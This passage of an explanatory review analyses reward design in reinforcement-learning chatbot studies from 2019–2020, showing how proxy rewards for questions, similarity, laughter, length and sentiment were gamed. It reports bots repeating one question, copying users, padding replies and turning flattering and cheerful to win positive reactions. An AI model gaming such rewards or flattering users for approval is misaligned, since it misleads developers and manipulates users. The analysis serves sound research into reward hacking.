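Together, these exemptions cover some whole sentences. In "what do you do?", the first word is a question word and the other three are on most stop-word lists, so under the self-play rule a bot could ask it in every turn without penalty and collect the full question reward each time. The 2020 rule doesn't exempt question words separately, so the result depends on the stop-word list. Neither paper publishes its list, but the standard English list in the language-processing toolkit NLTK contains "what", "do" and "you". It also contains every word of "how are you?"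 and "what about you?", two of the questions a chatbot is most likely to overuse.

The penalty also misses ideas repeated in different words. A bot that says "I enjoy music", then "I love songs", then "I adore tunes" makes the same point three times without reusing any word the penalty counts.

### Similarity

A bot that wanders off the subject is a bad listener, so all three papers rewarded replies that resemble the user's last message. They first turned each message into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The self-play version then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

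similarity = (u · b) ÷ (|u| |b|),

where u is the embedding of the user's message and b is the embedding of the bot's reply. The highest possible value is 1.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. In this example, the user writes "I'm learning the piano", which has the embedding (4, 3).

| Bot's reply | Invented embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
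| "I'm learning the piano." | (4, 3) | 1.00 |
| "I'm learning the violin." | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "Who is teaching you?" | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

The reward ranks a copy of the user's message first and the best reply last. No reply can score higher than a copy, whichever embedding the designer chooses. The repetition penalty wouldn't necessarily stop the copying, because the self-play version counts only words repeated from the bot's earlier turns.

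The choice of embedding affects the reward for any reply that isn't an exact copy of the user's message. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used Infersent, a network trained to classify whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The reward uses only the distance between Infersent's embeddings, not its classification. Saleh and colleagues switched to another network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, because earlier work had found that it agreed better with human judgements of dialogue. The 2020 paper used the Universal Sentence Encoder too, and added a second reward for the number of words that the two messages share, which copying the user also maximises.

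The researchers chose these rewards because, according to psychology, people who match each other's style of speaking tend to get on better. But a reply that only repeats the user's words can also get a high similarity score. See and colleagues had already found that making replies more related to the user's message, by a similar measure, did not improve ratings for listening.

### Laughter and length

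The laughter reward counts strings in the user's next message. The 2019 version counted only "ha", so "hahaha" scored 3. The 2020 version also counts other strings, such as "lol". The count goes up when a user laughs at a joke, but also when a user writes "hahaha you make no sense". It also depends on typing habits, so a user who types "hahahahaha" can score five times as much as a more amused user who types "ha".

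The papers describe the rule as counting occurrences of a string and don't say whether the string has to be a separate word. If the program counts every occurrence, "I hate that chat" scores 3, with one "ha" in each of the last three words. Because the rule scores the user's message, a bot could ask for one that scores well, for example with "Type hahaha if you can read this."

Two further rewards, both used in 2019, are based on the assumption that a long chat is a sign of interest. One is the number of words in the user's next message. A reply that prompts "What? I don't understand what you mean" gets a reward of 7, while one that prompts "Great, thanks!" gets 2, so a confusing reply can get a higher reward than a helpful one.

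The other starts from N, the number of turns in the whole conversation, and shares out credit for it. The reply at turn n receives

γ^(N − n) × N,

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This formula seems to work against its own purpose. In a conversation of 20 turns, the largest reward goes to the reply just before the end, which may be the one that made the user leave. Both offline papers use the same symbol for the discount in training, which they set to 0.5. If that value applies here as well, the reply at turn 19 earns 10 points when the conversation ends at turn 20, but only about 0.015 when the user stays until turn 30. Adding the discounted rewards of the later replies, with the same discount per turn, brings the second figure to about 0.16, which is still far below 10. A bot that wanted to maximise this reward late in a conversation would say goodbye.

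A discount closer to 1 would reduce the problem. But even a sound formula for length would reward conversations that continue because the user is arguing or trying to get an answer the bot keeps failing to give. The crowdworkers who tested these bots also had to chat for a minimum number of turns before rating them, so the first few turns are weak evidence of their interest.

### Toxicity

Saleh and colleagues added a penalty for offensive replies, using a classifier that combines two simple statistical methods, Naive Bayes and logistic regression. It was trained on 160,000 online comments from a public competition, labeled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. The reward is the negative of the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic, so a reply with a probability of 0.9 gets −0.9.

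They expected this reward to be harder to exploit than the one for questions. It may be, in that no single punctuation trick satisfies it. But a reply only has to be inoffensive, and "I don't know" usually qualifies, so the reward brings back the dull replies that reinforcement learning was supposed to prevent. The classifier's errors and biases also become part of the reward.

### Which rewards need a user

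Each paper added its rewards together with fixed weights. The table groups the rewards by what the bot needs in order to earn them. In the 2020 column, the figures for repetition and similarity each combine two rewards with a weight of 0.15.

| Reward | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Saleh and colleagues | Jaques and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bot's own text** | | | |
| Questions | 0.157 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
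| Bot's sentiment | – | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Repetition | – | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Toxicity | – | 0.05 | – |
| **Bot's text and the user's last message** | | | |
| Similarity | 0.138 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **User's reaction** | | | |
| User's sentiment | 0.142 | – | 0.10 |
| Improvement in sentiment | 0.142 | – | – |
| Laughter | 0.153 | – | 0.10 |
| Words in the user's reply | 0.148 | – | – |
| Length of conversation | 0.120 | – | – |
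| **Total weight on the user's reaction** | **0.70** | **0** | **0.20** |

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues described the question reward as "easily exploitable by the agent itself" but grouped similarity with the rewards that depend on the user. The bot can also earn the similarity reward before the user reacts, by copying the message it is replying to. In 2020 they put similarity in a separate group of interaction rewards. The total weight on rewards the bot can earn without a user reaction rose from 0.30 in 2019 to 0.80 in 2020.

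The rewards changed partly because the researchers tried to choose them using evidence. For the 2020 paper, they computed 30 candidate rewards on recorded chats and checked which were higher for replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length and the use of rare words were not, so they dropped both. They didn't follow the results entirely consistently. An appendix lists sentiment, laughter and the two repetition measures as the bot rewards that were associated with upvotes, but the final mixture includes questions and leaves out the bot's laughter. They then chose the weights by chatting with the resulting bots, and tried only three sets. The votes were also for replies from bots that had learned by imitation, so they have the same limitation as the correlation behind the hybrid score.

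A reward's weight is only a rough guide to its influence, because a reward that varies a lot affects the total more than one that hardly changes. Saleh and colleagues dealt with this by standardising each reward, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising also turns the absence of a penalty into a bonus. Suppose the average repetition penalty is −2, with a standard deviation of 2, and 30% of replies earn a question reward of 1. A bot that asks "what do you do?" for the tenth time gets no repetition penalty, which adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 to its total after standardising and weighting. The question adds 0.25 × 1.53 = 0.38, for a total of 0.88. A thoughtful statement that reuses four content words and asks nothing gets −0.66 from the same two rewards. The other three rewards have a combined weight of only 0.25, so they would need to differ sharply between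 the two replies for the statement to score higher.

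## Learning from recorded human chats (2019–2020)

In a 2019 preprint and a 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models on recorded conversations between people and chatbots. Unlike standard methods, theirs kept the models close to ordinary English. But people rated the trained models below the base model, even when those models earned more reward from people's reactions.

Learning from recorded chats is safer than learning live because researchers can filter the recordings and test the new model before the public talks to it. A chatbot that learns directly from its users can pick up their abuse. For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 dialogue models by imitation and put models online for people to chat with. They collected 46,061 exchanges (a user's message paired with the bot's reply) and kept 45,179 after removing profanities, invalid inputs and one-character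 messages.

| | 2019 preprint | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded exchanges | 14,232 | 46,061 |
| People who rated the trained bots | 90 | 80 |
| Ratings | 718 | 600 |
| Share of the reward that penalised repetition | none | 30% |

The base model in 2019 was one of the bots trained to reproduce the outputs of the emoji network and Infersent, while the main 2020 experiments used a version without that extra training.

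Some evidence suggested that users' reactions would make a good reward. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had compared the 100 best-rated and 100 worst-rated conversations on their platform, all with bots that had learned by imitation. In the better ones, users wrote longer messages and sounded more positive. Many people also left a chat soon after writing something negative.

### Why Q-learning overrates words it has not seen

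REINFORCE needs replies written by the current policy, with a score for each. The recordings contain replies written by other bots, and nobody knows how the users would have reacted to different ones. Jaques and colleagues therefore used Q-learning, which can in principle learn from anyone's conversations. A network estimates a value Q(s, a) for every word a that could follow the text s. The value is the total discounted reward to expect after choosing that word and then continuing as well as possible. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

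target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the text with the new word added, and the maximum runs over all words a′ that could come next.

Taking the maximum causes trouble because it favors values that the network has overestimated. At almost every point in a recorded chat, the data contain only one next word out of a vocabulary of 20,000, so the network has to estimate the values of the other 19,999, and some estimates will be too high and some too low. Suppose all the true values are equal and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. With 8 possible actions, which Jaques and colleagues give as typical for a computer game, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. With 20,000 words, it is too high by about 4.0 standard deviations.

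The error then spreads back through the text, because each inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous word. If the maximum adds an error of e at every step, the overestimate settles at γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. That equals e with the discount of 0.5 used in the 2020 paper, but it would be 99e with a discount of 0.99. The overestimate can be even larger in real networks. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a loop in which raising the value of one action also raises the values of similar actions, including the overestimated one that caused the increase.

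As the formula is written, the low discount factor applies at every word, so a reward ten words away counts for about a thousandth of its value. A model trained this way can hardly plan beyond the reply it is writing, although planning over several turns was one reason for using reinforcement learning in chat.

A model that keeps talking to people can correct its overestimates, because it tries the overvalued word, gets a poor reaction and lowers the estimate. A model that learns only from a fixed set of recordings never gets that reaction, so it can't make the correction. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup used a simulated hopping robot to train two agents with the same algorithm on the same data. Only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other, which learned offline from the recorded actions, did much worse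 in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the offline agent soon began to prefer actions the expert would not have taken, because it had overestimated their value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same explanation for why Q-learning fails on fixed data.

### Pessimism and a penalty for drifting

Jaques and colleagues' first remedy was to make the estimates pessimistic. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, so the same input gives slightly different estimates on each run. They ran the network five times and used the lowest estimate in the target. For example, if a familiar word gets estimates of 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one gets 2.1, 0.4, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9, the unfamiliar word has the higher average, 1.52 against 1.08, but the familiar word has the higher minimum, 1.0 against 0.4. Taking the minimum helps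 when the estimates disagree, but if all five are too high by the same amount, the minimum is too high as well.

The more important remedy was the KL penalty. The objective is the one given earlier, average reward ÷ c minus the KL divergence from the base model, and the 2020 paper set c to 2. Spread over individual words, it pays the policy

r/c + log p(word | text) − log π(word | text)

for each word, where p is the base model's probability and π is the policy's. The two logarithms do the penalty's two jobs, favouring plausible words and keeping several in play. Because the policy stays near language the base model knows, it also has less opportunity to exploit bad estimates for strange words.

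Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had already used this objective to write melodies and design molecules. Their base network for music put 63% of its notes in excessively repeated runs. After they trained it on rules of composition with a penalty for drifting from the original network, that share fell to nearly zero and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone lost so much of its earlier training that the base network gave its notes probabilities close to those of random notes. In the molecule task, the model exploited flaws in the reward even when trained with this objective. It scored well with useless output, such as the one-letter molecule "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties for both.

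The 2020 paper tested two versions of the method on dialogue. KL-control Q adds the penalty to ordinary Q-learning. KL-control Ψ (the Greek letter psi) also replaces the maximum with a softer calculation,

log Σ p(a′ | s′) × exp(G(a′)),

where G(a′) is the scaled reward and future value of the next word a′, before the base model's log-probability is added. A word with a low base probability now has little influence unless its estimated value is very high. For example, suppose the base model gives "fine" a probability of 0.999 and "Tuesday" a probability of 0.001. Both have a true value of 1, but the network estimates 4 for "Tuesday". An ordinary maximum over these values would pass back 4, while the softer version passes back 1.02. If the estimate for "Tuesday" were 10, the softer version would pass back 3.2, so a large enough error still gets through.

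### What happened without the KL penalty

Jaques and colleagues compared these models with Batch Q, which applies ordinary Q-learning to the recorded chats with neither remedy. Batch Q learned to ask a question in every turn and to make every reply the maximum length of 30 tokens. Its English broke down, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" and "you are so good for you" that did not come from the recordings.

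The question reward explains part of this, since it did not depend on whether a question made sense. It had a weight of only 0.10 in the 2020 reward, so even a small component can shape most of what a model does. The length of the replies is harder to explain, because the question reward does not increase with length. The network may overestimate the value of words it has not seen, in which case continuing a reply would always score higher than ending it.

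Measurements during training are consistent with this explanation. The KL divergence from the base model rose quickly and kept rising without the penalty, but stayed lower throughout with it.

Jaques and colleagues also tested a rival method from Fujimoto and colleagues, adapted to text. It draws several plausible words from the base model and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Although every candidate is plausible, this method got the worst fluency ratings of all. The researchers think its Q-network drifted away from realistic language, so its values for ordinary words became meaningless and led to poor choices. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the original method, which was designed for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and includes a step for adjusting them that has no counterpart with words.

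### Higher rewards and lower ratings

For the 2020 test, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk each chatted with seven or eight bots for at least six turns. They rated each bot on the five seven-point scales that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used. The total is the sum of these five ratings and can range from 5 to 35. Each bot received 40 ratings. The last two columns show each bot's upvotes minus downvotes, and how much positive sentiment, laughter and similar behaviour it drew from users. Both are z-scores, in which 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.

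| Bot | Fluency | Diversity | Total, with 95% interval | Votes | User signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.83 | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 2.88 | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 2.73 | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Rival method | 1.49 | 3.22 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 2.15 | 1.60 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
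| Batch Q | 2.85 | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

Both KL-control bots clearly beat Batch Q and clearly lost to the base model. The difference between the two KL-control bots is too small to mean much. The base model was itself rated poorly, averaging 2.65 out of 7 for quality. KL-control Q scored 2.23 for quality, and chance could explain that gap. Its lower total comes mostly from diversity, fluency and empathy.

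Batch Q scored 2.85 for fluency in this test despite its broken sentences, almost the same as the KL-control bots, so these ratings do not show that the KL penalty preserved good English. The 2019 ratings fit the sample replies better, with 2.36 for Batch Q against 3.24 and 3.73 for the KL-control bots. The dropout minimum did little in either test. Jaques and colleagues say it modestly improved fluency, but in the table it lowered fluency from 2.85 to 2.15.

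Ranking the bots by user signals gives a very different order. KL-control Ψ drew the most positive reactions, at 0.25, and the base model came fourth at −0.04, below Batch Q. Across the six bots, the total rating has a correlation of 0.96 with votes but only 0.16 with user signals. Six bots are too few for a precise correlation, and the paper gives no intervals for the signals. Still, a developer who looked only at user signals would have replaced the base model with a bot that people liked much less.

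One of the sample conversations suggests how this can happen. A user asks what's up, and the KL-control bot wishes them a great day. The user thanks it and calls it very sweet. The bot then says "i'm so excited" twice in one sentence. The thanks count as positive sentiment, so the exchange earns a reward even though the bot didn't answer the question and had little to say.

The learning algorithm itself worked in settings where the score was reliable. Jaques and colleagues also tested it on CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Across 50 trials per condition, it consistently did better than the other offline methods, including Batch Q. A higher CartPole score means that the pole stays up longer, which is the goal of the task. In chat, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, but the proxy reward still determined the direction. Later research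 found further limits to what such penalties can prevent.

The 2020 paper also presents results for a second base model as a replication, but these repeat the ratings from the 2019 preprint and add a score of 18.59 for that base model. The trained bots again scored lower, with 14.67 for KL-control Ψ and 13.98 for KL-control Q. The printed total for Batch Q is 11.91, but its five ratings add up to 10.92. User signals also differed much less in these results, at 0.03 for KL-control Ψ and −0.05 for the base model. Ratings therefore fell with both base models, but user signals rose substantially only in the new 2020 results.

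### Repetition despite a penalty for it

The trained bots repeated themselves more than the base model did, both within replies and across the conversation. Even the KL-control bots did this, although 30% of the weight in their reward penalised repetition. Users noticed, and diversity accounts for the largest part of the gap in ratings.

Jaques and colleagues suspect that there was too little data. A few kinds of conversation earned high rewards in the recordings, and the models may have narrowed their replies to imitate those. The researchers did not test this by varying the amount of data, but their two papers allow a rough comparison, although the base model and the other rewards also changed between them. In 2019, with less data and no penalty on repetition, the diversity rating fell by 1.24 points for KL-control Q and 1.84 for KL-control Ψ. In 2020, with three times the data and a repetition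 penalty, it fell by 1.40 and 1.75. Neither the extra data nor the penalty seems to have helped much.

The model's short memory may also have contributed. The model kept only the last five messages, but the penalty counted words repeated from anywhere in the conversation. It could therefore lose reward for repeating a word from an earlier message that was no longer in its input.

### Training on one reward at a time

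In the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues also trained eight bots with KL-control Ψ, each on a single reward.

| Reward | Diversity | Total, with 95% interval | User signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less repetition | 2.95 | 15.48 ± 1.97 | 0.05 |
| Words shared with the user's message | 2.98 | 14.60 ± 2.00 | −0.18 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 2.88 | 14.53 ± 1.96 | −0.07 |
| User's sentiment | 2.90 | 14.40 ± 2.25 | 0.05 |
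| User's laughter | 3.05 | 14.28 ± 1.96 | 0.01 |
| Questions | 2.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 | 0.09 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 2.38 | 12.85 ± 1.77 | −0.11 |
| Bot's sentiment | 1.88 | 12.05 ± 1.91 | 0.14 |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of these rewards. The bot that avoided repetition has the highest total, but it leads the question bot by only 1.43 points, with a margin of error of about 2.9. Its lead over the bot trained on its own sentiment is 3.43 points, which exceeds the margin of error, but this also needs some caution because it is the largest of 28 pairwise differences among the eight bots. None of the eight scored above the base model's 16.03.

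The bot trained to sound positive got the lowest ratings but drew the most positive reactions from users. Repeating a few cheerful lines could explain both results, and the bot's diversity rating was only 1.88 out of 7. People may answer a friendly line politely each time it appears and still rate the conversation poorly afterwards.

The repetition bot also helps to explain why the penalty failed in the combined reward. This bot was trained on the penalty alone, yet its diversity rating of 2.95 was still well below the base model's 4.05. This suggests that the penalty didn't fail simply because the other 70% of the combined reward outweighed it. The training itself seems to have narrowed the replies, as Jaques and colleagues suspected. The bot's total rating stayed close to the base model's because its fluency rating was about the same and its empathy rating was higher (3.65 against 3.08).

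All eight bots scored higher than the KL-control Ψ bot trained on the combined reward, which got 11.30. This is some evidence against the idea that several rewards together are harder to exploit than one. In the 2019 results, however, the combined bot scored 14.67, near the top of the single-reward range of 12.43 to 15.40. In both studies, the bot rewarded for user sentiment had the highest quality rating of the single-reward bots (2.47 in 2019 and 2.60 in 2020), though by small margins.

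Jaques and colleagues conclude from the single-reward test that users' implicit signals work better than their votes. People rarely pressed the voting buttons, so the votes gave the model little to learn from, whereas every message has a sentiment score. The bot trained on votes did not win more upvotes than the other bots, but its total score of 14.53 was the third highest of the eight, slightly above those of the bots trained on user sentiment and laughter. The test therefore does not show that training on implicit signals produces a better bot.

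### Choosing rewards from votes and private chats

The researchers also used the votes to help choose the 2020 rewards. The bot's own sentiment was among the measures that were higher in upvoted replies, but the bot trained on it alone was rated lowest of the eight. A positive reply in the recorded chats was probably a pleasant change from a dull or rude one, but positive replies were the norm for the trained bot, so one more pleased people much less.

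The researchers chose both the reward weights and the final version of each bot by chatting with the bots themselves. They saved each bot at three points in training, talked to all three versions and kept the one they liked best.

This was a sensible precaution, because a version with a higher reward was not necessarily a better conversation partner, and a person can spot a bad bot within minutes. It also means that the published ratings reflect the researchers' judgement as well as the reward. The researchers had already removed some of the worse versions, and the bots still scored below the base model. Other groups would find the selection hard to reproduce, since it depended on the taste of a few people. They also could not retrain the models on the same chats, which Jaques and colleagues could not release because they contain personal information such as names and locations.

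### Cheerfulness and flattery

After training, Jaques and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the bots had become more cheerful and polite. They had not planned to study this, so they made lists of phrases afterwards and counted how often the bots used them. The lists in the 2020 paper cover four types of phrase:

- compliments, such as "you are beautiful" and "i love the way you"
- politeness, such as "have a great day" and "no worries"
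- support, such as "you're not alone" and "it will get better"
- cheerfulness, such as "excited" and "looking forward"

Because they wrote the lists after seeing the change, the counts describe what happened but are not an independent test of it.

No reward was specifically for compliments, but most of the 2019 reward depended on the user's reaction. Compliments probably raised the reward because people tend to respond to them warmly. The bots trained only to make users laugh also became "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others, which suggests that kind words got a "haha" more reliably than attempts at jokes.

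Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards were not enough to raise human ratings, at least with the data they had, and that they probably missed part of what makes a conversation good. They suggest that future rewards may need to take many turns into account. But they also argue that lower ratings can be acceptable, because some applications need a bot that is appropriate, positive and polite, even if some users find it a worse conversation partner. Reinforcement learning, they argue, lets designers push a model in that direction. Their results support this on tone, since the bot they trained to sound positive was more positive in new conversations than both the base model and a model trained by imitation with extra information about sentiment.

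A company that runs a help desk might reasonably make that trade, but it would need to check that it was getting the behaviour it wanted, because a sentiment score does not measure politeness or appropriateness. The lower ratings were also averages over all the participants, who were online workers in the United States, rather than the complaints of a few users with unusual tastes.

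## Learning from self-play (2019–2020)

Self-play lets a model try replies that don't appear in any recorded chat. Saleh and colleagues used it to train dialogue models on the five rewards described earlier, then had people chat with the models. The best-rated and worst-rated models in the study were trained with the same reward, for asking questions, but with different methods.

### Planning a reply before choosing its words

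The base model, VHRED, has three networks. An encoder reads the latest message word by word and turns it into a vector. A context network then updates a summary of the conversation once per message. The model uses this summary to compute the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and draws a list of 600 numbers, called z, from that distribution. A decoder then writes the reply one word at a time, using both z and the summary. z works as a rough plan for the reply, because a different draw can lead to a different reply to the same message.

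Saleh and colleagues treated the drawing of z as an action that reinforcement learning could improve. Their method, Variational Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (VHRL), minimises

−(α R log p(z | s) + β R log π(words | z, s)),

where s is the conversation so far and R is the discounted sum of rewards from this reply onwards. The constants α and β set how strongly the plan and the words respond to the reward. The comparison method, which they call REINFORCE, applies the reward only to the words. The loss has no KL penalty.

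For a single number in z, with mean μ and variance σ², the reward pushes the mean in proportion to

R × (z − μ) ÷ σ².

If the mean is 0, the variance is 0.25 and the model draws 0.3, a reward of 1 for the reply gives a push of +1.2, and later plans will tend to lie closer to 0.3. A reward of −1 gives a push of −1.2, and later plans will tend to lie further from 0.3. Every word of the reply depends on z, so one such change can alter the whole sentence.

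Yarats and Lewis had already separated a message's meaning from its wording in goal-oriented dialogue systems (*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, 2017). They report that self-play then improved the model's decisions without making its language diverge from human language.

VHRL trains its two levels together, and corrections to the words also adjust the network that makes the plans. When Saleh and colleagues instead trained the levels in alternation and stopped the word-level corrections from reaching the planning network, the bot's total human rating was 12.24, compared with 14.49 for the full method. They argue that the space of possible plans has so many dimensions that it is hard to search without guidance from the decoder.

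### Why repetition is hard to learn word by word

Each training conversation began with a random sentence from the training data. The policy and a fixed copy of itself then wrote three replies each, for seven utterances in all. The copy did not learn, so the two could not drift into new habits together. Saleh and colleagues kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off topic. But this meant that the policy's last reply had only two earlier replies of its own to repeat. Training therefore never penalised a bot for repeating a line ten messages later, which a person chatting with it would notice.

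Suppose the bot has said "I play guitar" and now says "I play guitar most evenings". The repetition penalty applies to the whole reply, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of all five words in that context, including "most" and "evenings", which repeat nothing. Even "guitar" is a problem only because the bot has already said it. The model therefore needs many such examples to learn that the penalty depends on the overlap between two sentences. A swear word, by contrast, is offensive in almost any reply, so the model can learn to avoid it fairly directly from word-level training.

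The automatic scores fit this account. REINFORCE and VHRL did equally well on sentiment and toxicity, which depend heavily on word choice. VHRL did better on repetition and similarity, which depend on how a whole reply relates to another message. Saleh and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test it separately.

### One question, again and again

REINFORCE beat VHRL on the question reward because it quickly learned to repeat a single question, which earned the reward every time. A policy-gradient method can easily develop this behavior, since each reward makes the model more likely to ask the question again and earn another reward.

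People then chatted with ten bots, each trained by one method on one reward. They had to chat for at least three turns and could continue as long as they liked. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how far the replies depended on what the user had written). The table gives the totals as printed and the average chat lengths, whose unit the paper doesn't give.

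| Reward | REINFORCE total | VHRL total | REINFORCE chat length | VHRL chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |
| Less repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Less toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Positive sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |

The printed totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four ratings, and the paper doesn't explain why. The ratings add up to 11.23 for the repeated-question bot and 15.48 for the VHRL bot with the same reward, so the gap between the two bots is nearly the same whether one uses the sums or the printed totals.

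Most of these differences could be noise, but the one on questions is too large to be. *Towards Social and Interpretable Neural Dialog Systems* (Saleh, 2020), a thesis that covers the same experiments, gives standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 for the ratings. The repeated-question bot scored 2.45 for diversity, against 4.47 for its VHRL counterpart. If the two ratings are independent, that gap is nearly five times its standard error, even if each rating has a standard error of 0.3.

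The reward was the same for both bots, so the training method must have made the difference. VHRL may have taught the bot to ask better questions, or it may have optimized the reward less. In a sample chat, the VHRL bot asks different questions in three of its four replies, although "what do you like to do in your life?" adds little to "what do you do for fun?" To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to stop REINFORCE training early, when its bot asked questions as often as the VHRL bot, and have people rate that version. Saleh and colleagues did not report such a test.

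The results for the similarity reward are a reason to take the less flattering explanation seriously. VHRL achieved more similarity than REINFORCE, yet people rated its bot lower (11.14 against 12.10). Its contingency rating was also lower (2.22 against 2.73), although the similarity reward was supposed to encourage the bot to respond to what the user said. Saleh and colleagues found the same mismatch in a Transformer (a network design now standard in large language models) they had trained by imitation. Its replies were highly similar to the user's messages, but people did not find them especially responsive.

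The two methods differed on the automatic score for three of the five rewards. Of those three, repetition was the only one where the method with the better score also got the better rating. A stronger optimiser therefore helps when the reward is a good guide to quality, as it seems to have been for repetition, but can do harm otherwise.

Saleh and colleagues had argued for reinforcement learning over conditional training, the method in which See and colleagues labelled replies by feature. Their reason was that reinforcement learning can discover behaviour that is not in the training data. The repeated question is an example. Conditional training is less likely to produce it, because the model learns from replies that people wrote, and few people ask the same question throughout a conversation.

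### Long chats with a bad bot

The repeated-question bot had the longest chats but the lowest rating, so a designer who picked the bot with the longest chats would have picked the lowest-rated one. Across the ten bots, chat length and total rating have a correlation of −0.56. Without the repeated-question bot the correlation is −0.08, so the data don't show that long chats are generally a bad sign.

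Why people stayed is unknown. They may have found it harder to leave a bot that had just asked them a question. Some may also have kept going to see whether it would say anything else.

Like earlier work, Saleh and colleagues treated chat length as a sign of engagement. In their second study, of bots trained on all five rewards together, the VHRL bot had the longest chats, averaging 12.84, and they took this to suggest that users were more interested. But the repeated-question bot averaged 12.98. The base model had the shortest chats in the second study, at 10.94, and the second-highest rating. Across the six bots in that study, the correlation between length and rating is only 0.23.

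### Does combining rewards prevent exploits?

After seeing REINFORCE exploit the question reward, Saleh and colleagues argued that a combination of partly conflicting rewards would be hard to exploit so trivially. This is plausible for this exploit, because the repetition penalty for the tenth copy of a question can exceed the reward for asking it. In the combined reward, the penalty had a weight of 0.5, twice that of the question reward.

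| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 |
| Base model | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 |
| Transformer | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 12.36 |
| VHRL with the levels trained separately | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 |
| KL-control Ψ, trained offline | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 |

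The REINFORCE bot trained on the combined reward had a diversity rating of 3.67, compared with 2.45 for the one trained on the question reward alone. The ratings come from separate studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that combining the rewards removed the crudest version of the exploit.

Both REINFORCE and VHRL had lower diversity ratings than the base model, even though half of the reward's weight penalised repetition. The drop for VHRL, 0.17, is small enough to be chance. The drop for REINFORCE, 0.76, is about the smallest that chance would be unlikely to explain. Jaques and colleagues had a similar result with recorded chats, where the bots became less varied although 30% of the reward penalised repetition.

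The ratings also do not show that combining the rewards works better than using one alone. In the single-reward study, the four ratings add up to 15.48 for the VHRL bot trained on questions and 14.64 for the bot trained against repetition, both higher than the 14.49 for VHRL with all five rewards in the other study. But the totals may not be comparable, because different groups of workers may rate more or less generously and no bot took part in both studies.

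The single-reward study also left out the base model. Saleh and colleagues conclude from it that their rewards improve conversation, but it only shows which trained bots people preferred over others. Some or all of those bots could have been worse than the base model.

The claim could be tested directly by looking for exploits in what the combined bots wrote, but the paper's sample chats come only from the single-reward bots and the two models trained by imitation. A bot could, for example, have favoured questions made entirely of words the repetition penalty leaves out, and an average diversity rating would be a poor way to detect this. The researchers released their code and models, so others could run the test.

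*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a large language model on a weighted sum of rewards that included the predicted chance that the user would react with a heart. The share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to as much as 2.8%.

### A gain of 0.22 points

According to the 2019 paper's abstract, the VHRL bot significantly improved on state-of-the-art dialogue models. It scored 2.13 points higher than the Transformer on a scale from 4 to 28, but 0.22 points higher than its own base model. The comparison with the base model shows what reinforcement learning added.

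The paper gives no confidence intervals. In the thesis, Saleh reports using 50 workers per study and acknowledges that the ratings show no statistically significant difference between VHRL and the baselines. Saleh estimates that a study would need about 145 workers to reliably detect a half-point difference on one of the seven-point scales. VHRL's largest gain over the base model was 0.20 points, on the contingency scale. By the same calculation, detecting a difference that small would take around 900 workers.

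The thesis still calls the results suggestive when combined with the automatic metrics. But those metrics were the rewards, so a rise in them shows that the optimisation worked and adds little to the evidence that people liked the bot more. VHRL appears to have changed the model's behaviour without a measurable loss in ratings. That is better than the offline bots did against their own base models, and it may be enough for a designer who wants, say, less offensive language.

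### Less swearing and strange answers to insults

Saleh and colleagues checked the toxicity result with a measure that was not part of the reward. They gave their models 10,000 messages from the test data and counted the replies that contained a swear word. These made up 1.5% of the base model's replies, and less than 0.5% after training against the toxicity classifier.

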